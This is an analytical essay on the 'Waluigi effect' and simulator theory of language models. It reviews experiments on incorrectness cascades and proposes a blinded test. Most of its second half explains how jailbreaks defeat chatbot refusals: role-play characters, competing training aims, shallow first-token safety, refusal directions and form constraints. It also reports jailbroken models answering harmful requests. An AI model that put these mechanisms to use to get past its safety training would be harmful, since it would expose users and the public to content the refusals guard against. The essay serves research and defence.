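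Robert_AIZI planned the next experiment more carefully, to test whether a model that had already given wrong answers would go on to give more. In *Pre-registering a study* (7 April 2023), he set out his hypotheses, the statistics he would use to test them, and a preliminary list of 65 factual questions. GPT-4 had helped write the questions, and he had dropped or edited any that were ambiguous or that the model got wrong in early trials.

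*Research Report: Incorrectness Cascades* (2023) first found that the effect depended on the prompt and was small where it appeared, with accuracy falling in one case from 100 to 86 per cent. *I was Wrong, Simulator Theory is Real* (2023) then reported a bug in the code behind those results. Fixing it changed the results greatly, and the second report concluded that it might be possible to make a model lock itself into giving wrong answers. It expressed more confidence in the new results, partly because the old ones had seemed puzzling at the time. The first report had already listed as a limitation that wrong answers stayed below 15 per cent under every prompt except one labelled "Incorrect".

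This episode counts against the strongest form of the charge that the theory is untestable. The simulator picture yielded a prediction, and the researcher who tested it thought it had failed, then changed his mind when the corrected data came in. Pre-registration couldn't prevent a bug, but it did stop him from quietly choosing a different measure afterwards. *Research Report: Incorrectness Cascades (Corrected)* also cites less favourable evidence from 2022, when Burns, Ye and colleagues gave several models prompts containing wrong answers and found most of the models robust.

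But these experiments tested whether a model adapts to what has already happened in a conversation, which matters mainly for the drift conjecture. Nobody trained a model towards accuracy and then checked whether falsehood had become easier to elicit. A model without post-training might have behaved the same way.

### How the term spread

The term broadened as more people used it. By the time a commenter quoted Elon Musk on the subject, it had become an argument that anyone who tries to program morality creates "Waluigi together with Luigi", so an AI should aim at truth instead. That version drops the claim that training a model toward a property makes the opposite easier to elicit. It requires only that a model which can be good can also be bad, which is true of any model that has learned the difference.

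Other readers of *The Waluigi Effect (mega-post)* extended the idea in different ways. A former teacher took it to mean that anyone who wants to avoid a forbidden act must keep a vivid idea of it in mind. Another reader told GPT-4 that it was a brilliant propagandist for a political candidate, got a polemic against environmental regulation, and concluded that RLHF doesn't work very well. A chatbot that writes propaganda on request may be a problem, but it is following instructions, as its developers trained it to do, and not showing the opposite of a trained trait. The effect also appeared on Wikipedia's front page, and later posts that link to Nardo's cover subjects as different as burnout, parasitic AI and Tiantai Buddhism.

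None of this is Nardo's fault, and popular terms often become less precise. But we can't count a later author's claim that a model shows the Waluigi effect as evidence for her definition without checking what the author measured. In many cases, the author found bad behaviour after good training, which nearly every theory of language models allows.

### A test that could go either way

One critic in the thread still found the basic claim dubious after several attempts to engage with it. He accepted that a model trained on friendly text may come to understand unfriendliness better. He doubted that this would make it more inclined to be unfriendly, since RLHF typically compares a response with more of the desired property to one with less, and never rewards the opposite. Training that deliberately provokes bad behaviour in order to penalise it might be different, because the model then produces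 the opposite as well. He wanted Nardo to register her predictions in advance and test base and fine-tuned models blind.

He also pointed out that instruction-following is a confound. Developers train chatbots to follow instructions, so if a chatbot plays a villain on request better than its base model does, that may be because it plays every role better on request. Zhou and colleagues' comparison of base and post-trained models has the same confound. Wang's comparison of safety-trained models with helpful-only ones comes closer to isolating the trait, but it tested further training instead of prompts.

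A better experiment would train several copies of one base model. A neutral copy would learn to hold a conversation and follow instructions from examples that favour no particular trait. The others would get the same training plus one trait each. Comparing a trait copy with the neutral copy would remove most of the confound, because both follow instructions. Running the same prompts on the base model, inside a scripted dialogue, would show how much of any difference comes from learning to be an assistant.

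The traits should include some with moral weight, such as honesty and politeness, and some without, such as brevity or a dislike of croissants. Testing both kinds would help answer one commenter's question about how much of the effect comes from good and evil in stories and how much from opposites being easy to define. If instilling brevity makes long-windedness easier to elicit, that supports the reversed-sign explanation. If only the moral traits show an effect, stories are the more likely cause. Another commenter asked whether the jailbreaks would fail on a model never trained on fiction with such plots. That would be a more direct test, but it would require a new base model.

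Before training begins, people who don't know the hypothesis would write down the opposite of each trait, along with several control behaviours. The controls need to be as rare as the opposite in the neutral copy and get about the same score from the reward model. The scores need to match because, under the formula for ideal RLHF, a reward lower by 0.1 makes a behaviour about 0.7 bits harder to elicit when β is 0.2. If hostility scored much worse than a control such as riddles, it would become harder to elicit for that reason alone, and the test could miss a real Waluigi effect.

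The experimenters would then put a fixed set of prompts to each copy, from plain questions to open requests for the character, and blind judges would sort the answers. The measure is the rise in elicitation cost from the neutral copy to the trait copy, for the opposite minus the same rise for the controls:

D = [cost(opposite, trait) − cost(opposite, neutral)] − [cost(control, trait) − cost(control, neutral)]

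Finding about 100 examples of a behaviour is enough to estimate its log-probability to within about 0.3 bits. For a behaviour that occurs once in 10,000 answers, that takes about a million answers, which is feasible with a small model. Measuring at several points during training would also be useful, since the prediction in the September follow-up was that nothing would happen until training had progressed somewhat.

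Nardo and her critics should expect different results:

| Result | What it counts against |
|---|---|
| The opposite costs less in the trait copy than in the neutral copy | Critics who hold that training makes bad behaviour harder to elicit |
| The opposite costs more, but D is clearly below zero | The absolute reading, and critics who think opposites are nothing special |
| D is close to zero | Both readings, and Nardo's argument that the opposite comes almost free |
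| D is clearly above zero | Both readings, and any idea that training leaves the opposite within easy reach |

The formula for ideal RLHF predicts the third row when the rewards match, so the relative reading predicts that real networks depart from that formula in a particular direction. Each side would also have to say before the experiment how large a difference counts. One bit, a factor of two in probability, would be a reasonable threshold for most of the traits tested. Nardo could then no longer explain a result against her as a waluigi in disguise, and her critics could not dismiss a result in her favor as ordinary obedience to a strange prompt.

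## Do jailbreaks need an opposite character to explain them?

In *The Waluigi Effect (mega-post)* (2023), Nardo argues that many jailbreaks make the model's mixture of characters collapse into a waluigi. She wrote a jailbreak on that principle that cast the chatbot as the freed prisoner Chad McCool. She called its success "good evidence" for the simulator picture, though she had no controlled experiment.

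She thought the badly behaved character is already in the mixture, so a user who wants to jailbreak the model only has to write the kind of story in which that character would speak next. She wrote that many people mistakenly think of jailbreaking as tricking or coercing a well-behaved character, and she expected that approach to produce feeble jailbreaks. In the comments she was more cautious, calling her trials weak evidence and saying she might be overfitting.

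A successful jailbreak supports Nardo's theory only if success would be less likely under other theories. Chad's answers don't show which character gave them, since she accepted that a double agent would also give out forbidden information.

### Explanations without a villain

In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) proposed two causes of jailbreaks that don't involve characters. One is that a chatbot's training has competing aims. Developers train it to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, and some inputs make refusing conflict with the other two aims. Wei and colleagues point out that the RLHF recipe behind GPT-4's predecessor penalized moving away from the base model, so the training has to balance safety against staying close to the pretrained model.

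The formula for ideal RLHF shows how this could make refusal fail, and it applies in the same way whichever character is speaking. Suppose that refusing a harmful request earns a reward 1 higher than answering it, and that β is 0.2. Training then multiplies the odds of a refusal by about 148. If the starting model refuses a plainly worded request 10 per cent of the time, the trained model refuses it 94 per cent of the time. But if another wording makes refusal so unlikely that the starting model refuses only once in 10,000 times, the same training raises the rate to only 1.5 per cent.

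The other cause is that safety training covers fewer kinds of input than pretraining does. A model may understand a request unlike anything in its safety training, and so be able to follow it without having learned to refuse it. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) calls this pair of causes a prominent hypothesis but describes the specific reasons for such failures as "insufficiently understood".

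Safety training also seems to act mainly on how a reply begins. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) compared the base and chat versions of the open models Llama 2 and Gemma on 330 harmful instructions. Llama 2's chat version opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96 per cent of the time. When given the same harmful answers, the base and chat versions differed most in their predictions over the first few tokens.

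Qi and colleagues trace this to the training data. People who write example answers don't start helping with a crime and then refuse halfway through. In RLHF, the model's own replies to such requests nearly always open with a refusal, so harmful text seldom appears later in the reply, and training seldom penalizes it there.

Starting the reply with a refusal was enough to make a base model look safe. The base version of Llama 2 gave harmful answers to 69 per cent of the instructions, but to only 2 per cent when the researchers began its reply with "I apologize, but I cannot". If a chat model fails to open with a refusal once in a thousand times, and then behaves like that base model, the opening adds 10 bits to the improbability of a harmful answer and everything after it adds about half a bit. An input that prevents the opening refusal would then usually be enough to get a harmful answer.

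Refusal depends heavily on one direction in a model's activations, much as character traits do. Arditi and colleagues showed this in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024). When they removed this direction, chat models that had refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests largely lost the ability to refuse. Adding it made the models refuse harmless requests.

Later work suggests that refusal involves more than one direction. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compared 11 sets of refusals and found that declining for safety reasons has a different direction from declining because a request is unclear or beyond the model's abilities. Steering with any of these directions still gave much the same trade-off between refusing too little and refusing too much. The paper's explanation is that all the refusals share a core of features, while other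 features shape the style of each one. This research shows that a network can stop refusing without anyone having described a villain to it, though it doesn't explain why a particular input works.

Two critics of Nardo's post explained jailbreaks by the kind of text the model is continuing. One had described RLHF as adding a new genre, the conversation between a user and a chatbot, in which the chatbot normally refuses forbidden requests. This commenter thought Nardo's prompt pulled the model toward both that genre and fiction, and that the pull toward fiction was stronger until OpenAI patched the jailbreak. The commenter considered the Waluigi effect an interesting frame, but "not what explains the jailbreak behaviour".

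Quintin Pope gave a similar explanation, in which the model's broad expectations compete with the local context, whether or not that context is a story. He thought the same competition showed up in tasks where larger models do worse than smaller ones because they give more weight to the wrong source of patterns. In the worked example, the broad expectation is the factor of 148 from training, and the local context is whatever made a refusal so unlikely beforehand.

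### Where the explanations disagree

If jailbreaks work by summoning a waluigi, an input that suggests no character should seldom succeed. When a jailbreak does succeed, the model should become rude and deceitful as well as compliant, and the new character should still be there at the next question. The other explanations predict different results:

| Explanation | Input with no character | The model's other traits | The next question |
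|---|---|---|---|
| A waluigi takes over | Should seldom work | Should reverse as well | The waluigi should answer it |
| Competing aims | Can work | Change only as instructed | Depends on whether the instructions still apply |
| Gaps in safety training | Can work | Should stay the same | Refusal should return if the question is worded normally |
| Training on the first few tokens | Can work | Should stay the same | The new reply can open with a refusal |
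| Genre or local context | Can work if it doesn't read like a normal chat | Change to suit the text | Depends on whether the text still reads that way |

The refusal direction has no row of its own because it could be involved in all of these.

### Inputs with no character in them

The evidence on this prediction goes against Nardo. When Wei and colleagues tested GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude v1.3, the inputs that worked best on each model did not assign it a character. Anthropic appears to have trained Claude to refuse harmful role play, and Claude refused almost all the role-play inputs, even when the request inside them was harmless. The paper's text reports a success rate of zero for role play on Claude, but its results table shows 9 per cent for one role-play input. Yet for each of the 32 harmful requests in the main test, at least one input without role play worked on Claude. If most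 jailbreaks depended on getting the model to play a villain, training that blocked role play should have made Claude much harder to jailbreak.

More recently, *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) reported that constraining the form of a model's answer can suppress refusal, again without any character.

Comparisons between models of different sizes also favour the explanation that jailbreaks exploit gaps in safety training. Role play worked much more often on the smaller GPT-3.5 Turbo than on GPT-4, while some complicated inputs worked only on GPT-4, apparently because the smaller model couldn't understand them. One of Nardo's critics had predicted in 2023 that stranger prompts would work on more capable models.

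These success rates probably overstate how much harmful help the models gave. Wei and colleagues counted any on-topic reply as a success and did not score whether it was accurate or useful, although they say many of the replies looked informative. Their results are better evidence about when models fail to refuse than about what the models do afterwards.

Nardo claimed only that many jailbreaks summon a waluigi, so she could accept that others work differently. She could also say that a strange input suggests a strange speaker even when it doesn't describe one. That would preserve the simulator picture, but the speaker wouldn't have to be the Assistant's opposite. The base versions of Llama 2 and Gemma answered 69 and 85 per cent of Qi's harmful instructions without a villain in the prompt, so an input that only returned a chatbot to its base model's behaviour would usually succeed. Many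 characters a base model can write will answer harmful instructions, including otherwise polite and honest ones.

### Do the other traits reverse?

There is much less evidence about the model's other traits. DAN struck one reader as friendly and informative, and ChatGPT added a lecture on ethics after giving hot-wiring instructions. These examples suggest that refusal can fail while much of the Assistant remains, but they are only anecdotes. Wei's study can't settle the question because it recorded whether the model answered on topic, not what sort of character seemed to be answering.

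*Minionese* (2026), a study of model safety across languages, describes earlier experiments that found separate directions inside the network for recognising harm and for refusing. Under some jailbreaks, a model can still represent a request as harmful but no longer refuse it, so in those cases the jailbreak doesn't work by making the request seem harmless. This fits Nardo's rebel, who knows which rules he is breaking, but it fits a failure of refusal alone equally well.

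Researchers could distinguish a waluigi from a failure of refusal by measuring traits unrelated to the request. They could take the directions already found for evil and rudeness and check whether activations move along them during a jailbroken reply to a fairly neutral question. If a waluigi is speaking, activation along both directions should rise even when the input never asked for rudeness. If only refusal has failed, activation along the refusal direction should fall while the other two stay roughly the same.

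### Does the change last?

Nardo reported that Chad McCool made forbidden claims in the next scene with almost no further effort, because the well-behaved characters were already gone from the mixture. Three other people who tried her prompt got one forbidden answer, and then the model went back to responding as the ordinary Assistant.

These trials are only weak evidence against her. Suppose again that a waluigi answers a forbidden request 60 per cent of the time and a luigi 1 per cent, and that they are equally likely before the first answer. That answer raises the probability of a waluigi to about 98 per cent, so the model should answer the next forbidden request about 59 per cent of the time. One refusal would be unremarkable, and three users would all be refused about 7 per cent of the time. The users also asked different things and did not test the point systematically.

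The wording of one refusal is more informative. After playing Chad, ChatGPT declined the next request "as a language model". Neither a sincere Chad nor a rebel hiding his loyalties would describe himself that way, since both are human prisoners in the story. The model seems to have stopped writing the story, as the commenter who wrote about genres would expect.

*Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) suggests how this might happen. Chat software puts special tokens before each reply to mark the start of the assistant's turn. The researchers inserted these tokens partway through replies and examined the activations there. The longer a harmful reply had run, the more clearly these activations distinguished it from a harmless one. Activations at the reply's own tokens distinguished the two much less clearly. Because the special tokens come before every reply, they could reactivate the model's recognition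 of harm at each new question, even after a lapse. The researchers did not test this directly, and they did not study the 2023 version of ChatGPT.

The marker for the assistant's turn also complicates Nardo's claim that nothing in a prompt stands outside the story. ChatGPT users can't write it because the software filters such markers out of their messages, so one reader was surprised that the Chad McCool prompt worked at all. Another reader had considered whether a token that never occurs on the internet could guarantee truth, but concluded that it would mean only what the model learned in training, and that this learning might not carry over to harder cases. The assistant marker has the same weakness, since it keeps the model acting as the Assistant only as far as post-training has taught the model to connect the two.

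### When an input does assign a role

Characters still help explain inputs that describe one. In the tests by Lu and colleagues, pairing a harmful question with a suitable role made harmful answers far more common. Competition between following instructions and staying safe could explain some of that increase, because playing a role is also an instruction. But a request to play an angel is an instruction too, and playing a demon leads to more harmful answers, so what the model has learned about demons must matter.

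Describing a character isn't always enough to jailbreak a model, however. One of Wei's role-play inputs failed on all 32 requests when sent to GPT-4 as a user's message, but succeeded on about half when the same text was in the developer's instructions. GPT-4 may have given more weight to instructions from developers. A defender of the simulator picture could say instead that a developer's description is better evidence of who the Assistant is.

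The two kinds of explanation often describe the same event at different levels. Qi and colleagues explain the effect of a refusal opening by patterns learned in pretraining, where text that begins by refusing usually goes on refusing. This is close to what the simulator picture says about prompts, and their figures for the base version of Llama 2 look like a model weighing evidence:

| Opening supplied to the model | Harmful answers | Odds of a harmful answer |
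|---|---|---|
| None | 68.6% | 2.2 to 1 |
| "I apologize" | 14.4% | 1 to 6 |
| "I apologize, but I cannot" | 2.1% | 1 to 47 |

An apology cuts the odds by a factor of 13, and the next three words cut them by a further factor of about 8. People sometimes apologise and then help, but they seldom say they cannot help and then help anyway. The figures in the last row would be the same whether we describe the model as continuing a familiar sentence or as writing a character who refuses.

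Some defences can also be explained in terms of either tokens or characters. Qi and colleagues trained a model on replies that begin harmfully and then turn into refusals, which often made it more robust. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) tested a staged form of preference training on three models. Between the 20th and 100th tokens of a reply, the staged training suppressed unsafe text 2.7 times as strongly as the standard method, and the models were less likely to continue a harmful reply that had already begun. On the token account, this training extends safety deeper into the reply. In Nardo's terms, the model learns from Qi's examples that a character who has started to misbehave may still stop, so a bad first line no longer rules out the luigi.

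Researchers could test whether the character description adds anything by holding a chatbot's activations near the Assistant while giving it jailbreaks with and without a role. If this restored refusals only for jailbreaks with a role, characters would explain those jailbreaks and the other mechanisms would explain the rest. If it restored refusals for both kinds, even jailbreaks without a role would seem to work by moving the model away from the Assistant. If it restored refusals for neither, the model could stop refusing while still the Assistant, and the role would probably affect only how the answer sounds.
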